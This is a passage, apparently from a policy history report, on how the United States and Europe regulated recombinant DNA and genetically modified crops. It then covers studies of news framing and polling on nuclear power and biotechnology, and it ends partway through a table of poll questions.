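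The NIH committee spent its later decades mostly on human gene therapy, and it lost its power to approve trials in 1997. After a teenager named Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999, NIH found that researchers using the same type of virus as that trial had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that gene therapy no longer needed a special review on top of the FDA's. NIH closed the committee in April 2019 and replaced it with one that advises on new biotechnologies generally.

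The committee therefore lasted more than 44 years. In its first decade it also mattered for safety, because researchers who went ahead without the approval it required could lose their funding. Nobody has traced an outbreak to a recombinant laboratory organism, but the early hazards turned out smaller than Berg and others had feared, so it is hard to know how much harm containment prevented.

### The American framework of 1986

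By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered plants and microbes. President Ronald Reagan's administration described genetic engineering as an extension of ordinary breeding and worried that a special law would hold back a promising American industry. In June 1986, the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three existing agencies, using only the legal powers they already had. The EPA would handle plants that produce pesticides, the FDA would handle food safety, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would handle risks to other plants.

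People often call this system product-based, as its official justification did, but USDA's 1987 rules did not fit that description well. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had authority over "plant pests", organisms that injure plants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that APHIS extended this category to crops by treating a plant made using a plant pest as a pest itself until the developer proved otherwise. Most early developers used a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants and can carry new genes into their cells, so most engineered crops needed permission for field trials. From 1993, developers could petition APHIS to release a crop from the rules.

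A developer could avoid the rules by changing the method. In 2011 USDA decided it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the company had shot the genes into the plant on tiny metal particles and had used no plant-pest DNA. In 2016 it gave a similar answer about a mushroom that a scientist had gene-edited to slow browning. The same grass would have needed a permit if the company had used the soil bacterium to insert the genes. So whether the American rules applied depended partly on process, although officials justified the system by saying that process did not matter.

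### Substantial equivalence

The FDA followed the "ordinary product" description more closely. Under its 1992 policy, it presumed that food from an engineered plant was as safe as other food unless the new gene added a substance significantly different from what people already ate. A company needed advance approval only in that case. Otherwise it could consult the FDA voluntarily, as companies generally have done. Vice President Dan Quayle announced the policy as "regulatory relief" for an industry in which the United States led the world.

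In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, named the comparison behind this approach "substantial equivalence". A company compares the new crop with its conventional counterpart, measuring nutrients, natural toxins, known allergens and other features. Safety testing can then concentrate on the inserted trait, but any other differences need study too. For example, the developer of an insect-resistant potato would check that its natural toxin levels were normal, then test the new insecticidal protein separately.

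Critics objected that regulators had not defined how similar two foods had to be, and that chemical comparisons could miss unexpected effects. In 2003 the UN-backed body that sets international food standards partly agreed, describing substantial equivalence as only the start of a safety assessment.

Records of private discussions at the FDA became available through a later lawsuit. In a January 1992 memo, one official complained that the draft policy was forcing the conclusion that genetic engineering and traditional breeding did not differ, although the agency's technical experts believed they carried different risks. The memo suggests that political support for the industry influenced how strongly the FDA asserted that the two were similar. But other FDA scientists supported the policy, and a federal court upheld it in 2000.

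### The European directives of 1990

In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on engineered microbes in laboratories and factories and the other on releasing engineered organisms into the environment. The second, Directive 90/220, began with an issue that participants at Asilomar had postponed. Its preamble warned that living organisms could reproduce, cross national borders and cause irreversible effects. The European Commission's environment department, which led the drafting, also argued for common rules on economic grounds, because Denmark and Germany were writing their own laws and different national rules would divide the common market.

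The directive applied to any organism whose genetic material had been changed in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. This definition repeated, almost word for word, the justification for the law, that such organisms were "something new in nature." Because the definition depended on the process used to change an organism, the directive covered a crop with one inserted gene but exempted plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, even though these methods cause many random mutations.

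In Europe, a company seeking approval for a genetically engineered product had to apply to the authorities of one country, which assessed the risks and sent the file to the other countries. If any country objected, national representatives voted. A government could also temporarily ban an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous. These provisions later gave opponents several ways to block a crop, while opponents in the United States usually had to sue an agency.

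### From the first soya to the halt in approvals

In April 1996 the European Commission approved imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soya. Shipments reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya. American exporters said the two kinds were equivalent and that separating them would be a needless expense. Greenpeace and other groups replied that mixing them denied consumers a choice. The timing was bad for the exporters, because Europeans had just learned that "mad cow disease" could probably infect people, and newspapers would soon write about "Frankenfood".

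European law briefly included both descriptions. A 1997 regulation on novel foods created a quick notification procedure for products "substantially equivalent" to existing foods, including some made from engineered crops. Meanwhile, the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize despite objections from most member states, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks.

The last approvals under Directive 90/220 came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the European Union had rules on labelling and traceability. Seven other governments promised to be especially cautious. Governments used the existing approval procedure, rather than a new law, to block all approvals until May 2004.

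Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 release directive but kept its definition. It was explicitly based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. It also limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor crops after release. Two regulations of 2003 met the five governments' demands by requiring companies to keep records of engineered ingredients through the supply chain and to label food that contained or came from them, with an allowance of 0.9 percent for accidental mixing. The regulations also ended the quick procedure for substantially equivalent foods.

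European rules require a label on oil from engineered soya even if refining has removed all the DNA and left it identical to ordinary oil. The label tells shoppers how the oil was made, which fits the argument for consumer choice much better than an argument about toxic food. A government worried only about health would have had little reason to require it, so the rule is some of the clearest evidence that framing affected European law.

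### The WTO case

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. President George W. Bush said that Europe had halted approvals because of unscientific fears. The EU denied having a general moratorium and said it was assessing each application separately.

The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a moratorium, which had caused "undue delay". It also found that 24 individual applications had taken too long, and that six countries had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The complainants won on procedure, but the panel did not decide whether engineered crops were safe or, as the complainants described them, "like" conventional crops for the purposes of trade law. It also left the European legislation in place.

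Approvals resumed, mainly for imported animal feed, but national governments remained so divided that they rarely reached the majority needed to accept or reject a crop. The Commission usually made the final decision. In 2015 the EU let countries ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to claim that a crop was unsafe. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, used the new rule that year. California had similarly protected its restriction on reactors by giving an economic reason instead of a safety one.

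### Gene editing in European law

Gene editing made the European definition harder to apply. With tools such as CRISPR, a scientist can change DNA at a chosen point without leaving behind genes from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, compared it to a surgical scalpel, while others have likened earlier methods to a blacksmith's hammer. The scalpel metaphor suggests precision, but a precise change can still create a harmful trait.

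A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, asked the courts to treat newer techniques such as gene editing as genetic modification. On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice largely agreed. Directive 2001/18 exempted mutations made with radiation or chemicals because breeders had used those methods safely for a long time. The court held that techniques developed mostly since 2001 had no such record, so the directive covered them. A gene-edited plant therefore needed full approval even if it had the same mutation as an exempt plant.

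Inspectors could not always enforce the distinction, since laboratory tests cannot tell identical DNA sequences apart. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the law was unsuitable for some edited plants, and in 2023 it proposed a new one. A member of the European Parliament quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* called the techniques "modern breeding tools". Opponents spoke of "new GMOs", as in *New GMOs* (2026), a statement published by EUbusiness. England had already adopted the term "precision breeding" in its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, and British officials used similar words for the EU's new rules in Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

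Parliament and the national governments adopted the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) on 17 June 2026. It covers plants with targeted mutations or with genetic material that breeders could also have introduced by crossing. There are two categories:

- **Category 1** plants could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. Officials check the size and number of the changes, allowing more in plants with more copies of their genome. A plant that passes is exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms.
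- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules, with some adaptations. This category also includes any edited plant designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the genetic change.

EUbusiness is only half right to describe this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup rather than by how they were made. The method used to make a plant still determines whether the regulation applies, and the plant's genetic makeup then determines how strict the rules are. A developer who uses gene editing has to ask for verification, while a conventional breeder with an identical plant does not.

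Developers will be able to patent edited plants, but not traits or sequences that occur in nature. Farmers will keep the right to save and replant seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). The EU law therefore covers ownership, which Asilomar had set aside half a century earlier.

The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain under the older rules until then, and the European Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

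### A court rejects the new American rules

USDA spent sixteen years trying to modernise its plant-pest rules. In 2004 it proposed considering whether engineered plants could become noxious weeds as well as plant pests. Congress had broadened the department's authority over such weeds in 2000, and its auditors urged it to use that authority. A draft rule in 2008 drew more than 88,000 comments, and USDA withdrew it in 2015. A second draft in 2017 received only 203 comments, but USDA withdrew it too after some commenters warned of harm to innovation.

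The final rule of May 2020, known as SECURE, brought USDA much closer to product-based regulation. It exempted engineered plants that conventional breeding could have produced and had USDA assess others by the new trait and how it worked. The rule did not cover noxious weeds. Farm and food-safety groups sued, arguing that USDA had largely abandoned oversight.

On 2 December 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck the rule down for two reasons. First, USDA had spent years explaining why its approach to weeds was inadequate, then kept it without addressing its own criticisms. Second, USDA had exempted plants that conventional breeding could produce, on the assumption that conventional breeding was acceptably safe. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded in a 2002 study that this assumption was "not scientifically justified", and USDA did not mention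 the conflict in the rule.

This second point exposes a weakness in the "ordinary product" description. A new crop's resemblance to an old one shows that it is safe only if the old one is safe. The same 2002 study found that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding, which supports treating the two alike, but that could mean regulating both more strictly.

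The ruling left open the possibility that USDA could exempt edited crops, and it did not find them dangerous. The judge accepted another exemption, based on combinations of plant and trait, because in that case USDA had discussed the contrary evidence and explained why it disagreed. More than 200 crops had gone through the SECURE process, according to ASPB's *Policy Update*. The decision left their status unchanged because the judge thought reversing past clearances would cause chaos.

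The ruling restored the older plant-pest rules, and USDA restarted the procedures under them between January and March 2025. An engineered plant is again regulated if it is a plant pest, if the developer used a plant pest to make it, or if APHIS has reason to believe it is a plant pest. An edited plant with no link to a plant pest may be exempt. In 2026 the EU moved towards judging the finished plant, while the United States had returned to rules that depend partly on how the plant was made.

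USDA wants to change its rules for engineered organisms again. In May 2026 it requested comment on whether the rules should distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones at all, and said that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks (USDA, *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that USDA planned an interim rule called "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology". In November 2026 APHIS was still taking comments on a petition for engineered maize under the restored procedure (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

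### What the rules did for safety

The American Framework has lasted forty years, and the European definition of a genetically modified organism has been in place since 1990. The two systems' safety records are harder to compare, partly because the crops that reached the market have proved fairly safe to eat. A National Academies review in 2016 found no good evidence that these crops posed greater risks to human health than conventional crops. This finding supports the FDA's presumption for those crops, but it cannot show whether the FDA's voluntary system would catch a dangerous one.

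American regulators have been less successful at keeping unapproved crops out of the food supply. In 2000, taco shells were found to contain a variety of maize that the EPA had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Tests on people who reported reactions found no allergy to it. In 2006, traces of an unapproved rice appeared in American exports. Foreign buyers restricted imports, and Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

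After such cases, APHIS proposed better records, emergency plans and minimum distances between trial plots and other fields. In 2008 Congress told USDA to act on the issues APHIS had identified. The resulting 2020 rule extended the time for keeping records from one year to two, but required no new kinds of records from permit applicants. APHIS can affect safety by refusing field trials or attaching conditions to them, but these accidents did little to strengthen its rules.

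European regulators have stronger tools, including mandatory approval, monitoring after release and records that help them find and withdraw a product. The halt in new approvals from 1998 to 2004 probably did not prevent any harm. Europe went on importing soya it had already approved, and people elsewhere ate many of the delayed crops without measurable harm to their health. But the halt gave governments time to write the traceability rules, which would be useful if a crop turned out to be dangerous.

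The largest known environmental problem comes from how farmers use some of these crops. Herbicide-tolerant varieties let farmers spray a whole field, and years of relying on the same chemical have produced weeds that it no longer kills. In August 2026 APHIS cleared a Monsanto maize that resists four herbicides and, in some of its tissues, a fifth. The agency had concluded that the maize was unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than unmodified maize (*USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance*, 2026). That conclusion, which may well be correct, leaves open whether growing the maize will lead to more resistant weeds. The EPA regulates the herbicides themselves and can restrict how farmers use them.

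The new EU regulation addresses resistant weeds by keeping gene-edited herbicide-tolerant plants under the stricter rules. According to its preamble, such plants can cause the problem "regardless of the breeding technique", but the restriction does not apply to conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plants.

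## What studies of news coverage show

Researchers use old newspapers, magazines and broadcasts to learn how the media described a technology when a law was made, which statutes don't record. Because the coverage is dated, it can also help show whether a new description appeared before or after an accident or a law.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers usually use content analysis, which means sorting a large body of text into categories and counting the results. The researcher chooses a sample, such as thirteen issues of a newspaper per year, and writes rules for classifying each article, headline or statement, which assistants called coders then apply. For example, Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine articles on nuclear power by whether someone in the industry would be pleased or unhappy to see the title.

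To check that the rules are clear, two coders classify the same items separately. Simple agreement can be misleading, because coders will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each coder marks 80 of 100 articles as negative, and they agree on 84 articles. If they had marked articles at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

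kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would consider 0.5 too low and rewrite the rules.

A count of descriptions in the news can't show whether they were accurate or whether readers believed them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described a 13-year study of seven major American news outlets, which concluded that their nuclear coverage was unfair and had a "predominantly negative spin". The count supports the claim that coverage was negative, but to show that it was unfair, the researchers would also need an independent estimate of how dangerous reactors were.

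### Seven ways to describe nuclear power

The best-known study of nuclear coverage is Gamson and Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They sampled four kinds of American media from 1945 onwards: television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. Cartoons were useful because a cartoonist has to fit a whole argument into one image. Gamson and Modigliani identified seven interpretive packages:

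| Package | Argument | Stock phrase or image |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power brings growth, and its opponents fear change | People who would have kept kerosene lamps if the electric chair had come before the electric light |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil | "The whims of Arab sheiks" |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but so is the eventual price | "Damned if we do and damned if we don't" |
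| Runaway | People have released something they can't control | The genie that won't go back into its bottle |
| Public accountability | Companies profit and nobody makes them answer for the danger | "If Exxon owned the sun, would we have solar power?" |
| Not cost-effective | Reactors are a bad investment | "Good money after bad" |
| Soft paths | Society should use less energy and get it from gentler sources | "Split wood, not atoms" |

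Three of these packages are more ambiguous than they look. A writer who uses devil's bargain accepts both sides' main points and could still support or oppose a reactor. Runaway sounds hostile to nuclear power but often leads to resignation, since there is little point in regulating something already out of control. A supporter of reactors could accept the public accountability argument and ask only for a stricter regulator.

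For about two decades after the bombing of Hiroshima, the view of nuclear power as progress had almost no competition. Americans were frightened of the atom, but commentators directed that fear at bombs. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes a simple contrast between construction and destruction, in which the "peaceful atom" had an almost sedative effect on fears of the destructive one. Atoms for Peace therefore owed much of its appeal to the bomb.

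This helps to explain why journalists paid little attention when fuel melted in the reactor near Detroit in 1966. The accident at Three Mile Island thirteen years later also did little measurable harm to public health, but it dominated the news. By then, journalists had several critical packages for interpreting an accident. The comparison is imperfect, because at Three Mile Island the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area and more than 100,000 people fled, which would have been a major story under any framing.

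After Three Mile Island, "public accountability" and "runaway" became the main interpretations. Reporters went on to look for construction flaws, incompetence and poor management at other plants, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened both interpretations. "Soft paths", the interpretation closest to what many environmental activists wanted, rarely appeared. Coverage hostile to reactors was much more common than coverage of the alternative that opponents of nuclear power favored.

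Packages can also exist for years before journalists use them. In *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, Olds studied the opponents' own rhetoric up to 1979 and found four successive packages, which he called Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. He argues that this rhetoric went beyond what the media reported. If so, anyone who dates the start of opposition by counting news stories will place it too late.

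The favourable packages also survived. Big Think dates the first sign of a reversal to 2001, under President George W. Bush. Ainsworth (2026) describes how people who once associated nuclear power with catastrophe increasingly present it as necessary for cutting carbon emissions.

Gamson and Modigliani treated news and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, each drawing on the other. They did not claim that the media simply changed people's minds. Their study is strong evidence about which arguments were available to Americans, but much weaker evidence about which ones persuaded them.

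### When the tone changed

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones used the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, to track the number and tone of articles on nuclear power through most of the twentieth century. They also used a published index of congressional hearings to record how often Congress held hearings on the subject, which committees held them and whether they were critical. They compared these series with regulatory data, stock prices and the founding dates of interest groups, mostly by plotting them over time.

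Magazine coverage of nuclear power was mainly favourable in the 1950s and turned negative around the end of the 1960s. Congressional hearings increased in the 1970s, became more critical and spread to committees outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress abolished in 1977. The tone of magazine coverage therefore changed before most of the new committees became involved. Both changes were well under way before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have started either of them.

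It is less clear that the change in tone caused the spread of venues. Opponents had already stopped the reactor in Queens in the early 1960s, when national coverage was still friendly, so local opposition came before the change in magazine coverage. Critics then used courts and licensing hearings, and those disputes gave reporters critical stories to write. Baumgartner and Jones expected this feedback between image and venue, and a gap of a few years between the two curves cannot show which had the greater effect.

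Congress was also changing for reasons unrelated to reactors. Reforms in the early 1970s gave subcommittees more independence, and environmental and consumer groups were growing quickly, so hearings on many subjects would probably have multiplied anyway. Comparing many issues at once is one way to separate these general changes from those specific to nuclear power. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson explain in *Studying Policy Dynamics* that the earlier work covered nine issues and led to the Policy Agendas Project, a set of databases tracking what American government and media paid attention to after the Second World War.

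*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) later used similar records to study the link between news and congressional hearings more generally. It compares hearings with "media storms", which are sudden bursts of heavy coverage, and argues that hearings do not rise in proportion to coverage. A few weeks of intense coverage after an accident may therefore influence Congress in a way that years of mildly critical articles do not.

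### What accidents add

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland tested whether accidents change policy by themselves. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. Birkland found that the policy response depended on whether organised groups were ready to use the event, as well as on the size of the disaster.

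Hurricanes did enormous damage but had few permanent campaigners, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers argued for safer buildings. Environmental groups campaigned on oil spills. Supporters of a comprehensive oil spill law already had a bill and were waiting for a major spill when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress had failed to pass such a law for about fifteen years, but it passed one in 1990.

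Nuclear power was different again because both sides had organised before the accident at Three Mile Island. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* describes how each side could find support in the accident for its existing view. Optimists pointed out that nobody was hurt and that the emergency systems worked, while pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The accident gave Congress and the NRC an urgent reason to act but did not settle the argument about whether to build reactors.

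Birkland's comparison suggests that what follows an accident depends partly on which groups are already involved and what they already argue. This fits the response to Three Mile Island fairly well, since the new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning addressed complaints about accountability and competence. Those requirements would have made little sense as a response to a technology that nobody could control.

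Journalists also depend on officials in the first days after an accident, which limits their freedom to frame the story. *Risk Communication in Europe after Chernobyl* (Otway, Haastrup and colleagues, 1988) analysed coverage of the emergency in seven European countries and found that the media passed on official information reasonably well but had difficulty with technical subjects such as radiation exposure. Accurate reporting would also have reproduced any confusion in the official advice.

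### German coverage of reactors and genes

A chapter by the German media researcher Hans Mathias Kepplinger in Bauer's *Resistance to new technology* (1995) examines newspaper coverage of both technologies, so they can be compared within one country. For nuclear power, he sampled 2,002 issues of four national dailies and three weeklies from 1965 to 1986. Coders recorded 6,046 evaluative statements, meaning explicit judgements about nuclear energy or reports of good or bad events connected with it.

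Coverage was clearly favourable in the late 1960s and mainly negative by 1972. It became positive again in 1973, probably because of the oil crisis, and was negative almost continuously from 1974. This lasting shift came before the German anti-nuclear movement's first big confrontation, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, and five years before Three Mile Island. Few people noticed at the time because the papers were still publishing little about nuclear power. When they later published more, the tone seemed to have reversed suddenly.

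Journalists changed sides first and politicians followed. Companies that built or ran reactors barely appeared in the debate until the mid-1970s, about three years after environmentalists had entered it. The papers hardly quoted scientists during the crucial years. Kepplinger thinks the silence of these two groups may have sped up the reversal.

He also compared the coverage with national polls and concluded that the press was about two years ahead of the public and had shaped its views. His data don't fully support that conclusion. He had only eight polls between 1975 and 1986, and he estimated the missing years. *Stern* and *Der Spiegel*, two of the weeklies, moved ahead of public opinion by three and two years respectively. But two dailies moved at the same time as the public, *Die Welt* lagged by two years, and *Die Zeit* moved in the opposite direction. With so few data points, some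 of these patterns could be coincidence.

Kepplinger counted reports of bad events as negative statements, so more reactor breakdowns would make coverage look more hostile even if journalists' opinions stayed the same. Part of the change in nuclear coverage also came from German newspapers becoming more critical of technology in general. Between 1965 and 1986, the share of technology articles that contained criticism rose from 15–20 percent to 30–50 percent.

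Kepplinger and his colleagues analysed 524 articles on genetic engineering published in 18 newspapers and magazines between 1987 and 1989. Coders rated statements from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). The average in the 14 general newspapers and magazines was +0.09, close to neutral, but it varied by section. Science pages averaged +0.59, business pages +0.32, political pages −0.14, and arts and features pages −0.66.

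The political pages carried the largest share of the statements and relied on different sources from the science pages. When the science pages quoted or referred to an organisation with a stake in the dispute, it was a university, research institute or company 87 percent of the time. In the political pages the figure was 43 percent, and the rest were churches, campaign groups, the Green party and alternative research institutes. As genetic engineering became a political issue, coverage moved to reporters with different training and sources.

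Interviews with 30 scientists, 30 science journalists and 30 political journalists showed a similar divide. Two of the scientists took seriously the risk of environmental damage from accidents with engineered organisms, compared with 18 of the science journalists and 27 of the political journalists. Each newspaper also tended to quote experts whose views matched those of its own writers. Kepplinger interprets this as journalists choosing experts to support their opinions, but journalists may also have adopted some of their opinions from the experts they knew.

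German coverage of nuclear power turned negative and stayed negative for most of the period, while coverage of genetic engineering varied between newspapers and between sections of the same newspaper. Genetic engineering had no accident comparable to Chernobyl to make its coverage more uniform. The historian Joachim Radkau, in another chapter of Bauer's book, says many opponents had probably been waiting for one. The closest came in 1989, when contaminated tryptophan, a food supplement, killed at least 27 people and made well over a thousand ill. The manufacturer had used engineered bacteria, but three years later scientists still could not say whether the engineering was responsible, which made the case hard to use as proof.

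### Favourable coverage in America

American reporters covered biotechnology more favourably. In *Biotechnology and the American Media* (2002), Matthew Nisbet and Bruce Lewenstein analysed articles in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. Most of the coverage was positive and presented biotechnology as scientific progress or an economic opportunity. Scientists and companies featured prominently. Articles gave more space to ethical questions and public control during disputes such as those over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and over cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997.

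Those figures include medicine as well as farming, so coverage of modified crops alone may have been less favourable. Two national publications also can't represent local newspapers or television. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a hostile press pushed American regulators towards strict rules.

Biotechnology faced opposition in the United States despite its favourable coverage. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, also writing in Bauer's book, described persistent resistance from small farmers, religious groups, animal-rights campaigners and chefs, who boycotted an engineered tomato. She thought biotechnology had replaced nuclear power as the symbol of technology out of control. Nelkin described organised protest, while Nisbet and Lewenstein counted articles in the elite press. Both accounts can be true, since the opponents were active but did not dominate the coverage.

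### How "Frankenfood" spread

"Frankenfood", the most famous metaphor in the dispute over genetically engineered food, came from a reader of *The New York Times*. In June 1992 the paper printed a letter from Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, about the FDA's new policy on such food. Lewis joked that if companies wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", it might be time for the villagers to light their torches and march on the castle.

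The comparison with Frankenstein was older than Lewis's version. Radkau complained that German discussion of genetic engineering kept returning to "old Frankenstein fears", although he doubted that these concerned the most important problems. He was thinking mainly of the power to design human beings. Lewis's version applied the comparison to food, which concerned everyone who bought groceries, and it was short enough for a headline or a placard.

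In *Focus on Metaphors: The Case of "Frankenfood" on the Web* (2003), the communication researcher Iina Hellsten traced the word through newspapers and websites. It took time to become common and was used most in the late 1990s, when campaigners and newspapers, especially in Britain, used it against imported soya and maize. British coverage peaked in early 1999, after a dispute over experiments in which a scientist fed genetically engineered potatoes to rats.

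The word had existed for about six years before it became popular. It caught on only after the mad cow scare and the first imports of engineered soya, which suggests that the metaphor could spread only once people already distrusted food regulators. Counting uses of the word overstates support for the idea behind it, because the count includes articles that mock the term or quote it to disagree.

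British supermarkets reacted faster than lawmakers. The chain Iceland had announced in 1998 that it would remove engineered ingredients from its own-brand food, and several larger chains followed within weeks of the press campaign in early 1999. Companies had a commercial reason to respond to frightened customers whether or not the fear was justified. This is probably the clearest effect of hostile coverage in the history of either technology, but the decisions were made by companies rather than by government.

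### Did coverage lead policy or follow it?

Bauer compared the timing of press attention and official attention across technologies. He set coverage in each technology's busiest year at 100, so his curves show when coverage peaked but not which technology received more. German coverage of nuclear power peaked in 1979, 23 years after the OECD published its first policy report on the subject in 1956. German coverage of biotechnology peaked in 1989, seven years after the OECD's first policy report on it in 1982. An OECD report is a rough indicator of official interest, but in both cases officials were interested long before most newspapers were.

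News coverage of American nuclear power followed policy in the 1940s and 1950s, when the government controlled the information and journalists mostly repeated its optimism. Later, critical coverage came before the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and most of the hostile hearings, so it could have contributed to them. In Germany, too, journalists turned against nuclear power before most politicians did.

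In American biotechnology, news coverage mostly followed policy. Scientists started the rule-making themselves, and the White House wrote the 1986 framework while the national press was largely favourable. The word "Frankenfood" appeared weeks after the FDA policy it was used to attack, and that policy is still in place.

The "Frankenfood" metaphor had no part in Europe's original decision to regulate crops by how they were made. The European Commission proposed the release directive in 1988, a year before German coverage peaked and four years before anyone used the word. National bans on engineered maize began in 1997, also before the worst headlines. But the press campaign of early 1999 came a few months before five governments declared that they would block new approvals, and well before the labelling rules of 2003. The campaign probably made delay easier for politicians to defend and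 approval riskier for them. The argument about consumer choice had more influence on the content of the later rules.

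## What polls and focus groups show about trust and opposition

Polls and focus groups can show how people interpreted the descriptions they encountered in the news. American pollsters have asked about nuclear power regularly since the mid-1970s, so their results cover all three major reactor accidents. The best evidence on genetically modified food comes from European surveys and focus groups.

### American opinion on nuclear power

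The table below combines several poll series. The 1976 figures come from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on a large poll archive. Those for 1982–83 come from *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report for Congress. Bolsen and Cook collected the 1986, 1991 and 2001 figures in *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*. The rest are from Gallup, which has asked since 1994 whether people favour "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity".

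| When | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Building more plants | 48% | 31% |
| **March 1979** | **Three Mile Island accident** | | |
| 1982–83 | Building more plants | About a third | Over 50% |
| **April 1986** | **Chernobyl accident** | | |
| Days later | "Nuclear generation of electricity" | 34% | 49% |
| 1991 | Building more plants "to generate electricity" | 41% | 48% |
| 1994 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% | 37% |
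| 2001 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 46% | 48% |
| 2010 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 62% | 33% |
| Early March 2011 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% | 38% |
| **11 March 2011** | **Fukushima accident** | | |
| March 2012 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% | 40% |
| 2019 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 49% | 49% |
| 2025 | Using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 61% | 35% |

Support for building more nuclear reactors dropped sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, then partly recovered. The Harris poll asked people whether, in general, they were for or against building more reactors in the country. According to Resources, supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979 but fell to 12 by the following January.

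Opposition had already been growing before the accident. In October 1978 Harris found for the first time that a clear majority, 56 to 35 percent, opposed a plant in their own community, and a poll soon after the accident found almost no further change. Montana's voters also approved strict conditions on new reactors in 1978. Nationally, support kept falling after the first shock had passed, and polls in the Office of Technology Assessment's report show that most people opposed new plants by 1982–83. That was at least three years before Chernobyl, to which HuffPost dates the first national majority against new plants.

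Fukushima barely changed American support for nuclear power. Gallup finished a poll days before the accident and found the same level of support a year later. In another poll, reported by HuffPost, 38 percent said the accident made them less likely to support new reactors and 57 percent said it had no effect. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) describes opinion as returning to ambivalence some years after each accident. That fits Fukushima better than Three Mile Island, after which supporters of new plants took decades to regain their earlier lead.

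Opinion has also shifted a good deal without an accident. The only majority against nuclear energy in Gallup's series came in 2016, five years after Fukushima. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* points out that petrol was cheap that year, and suggests that inflation may have contributed to the recovery in support after 2021. Both explanations are plausible but rest only on timing.

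The newest polls show more support for nuclear power in general than for a plant nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy, the highest figure since Gallup first asked the question in 2013. But 53 percent opposed a plant in their area and 45 percent favoured one. Opposition was higher among women (67 percent) than men (38 percent). Opposition to a local plant has fallen from 63 percent in 2001 and is now lower than opposition to a local AI data center, which seven in ten Americans opposed in a Gallup poll.

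### How much depends on the question

Pollsters can get very different results on nuclear power within a few months. These are the answers to five questions asked in 2005, all from Bolsen and Cook's collection:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Building more plants "at this time" | 34% | 64% |
| Building a plant "in your area" | 35% | 63% |
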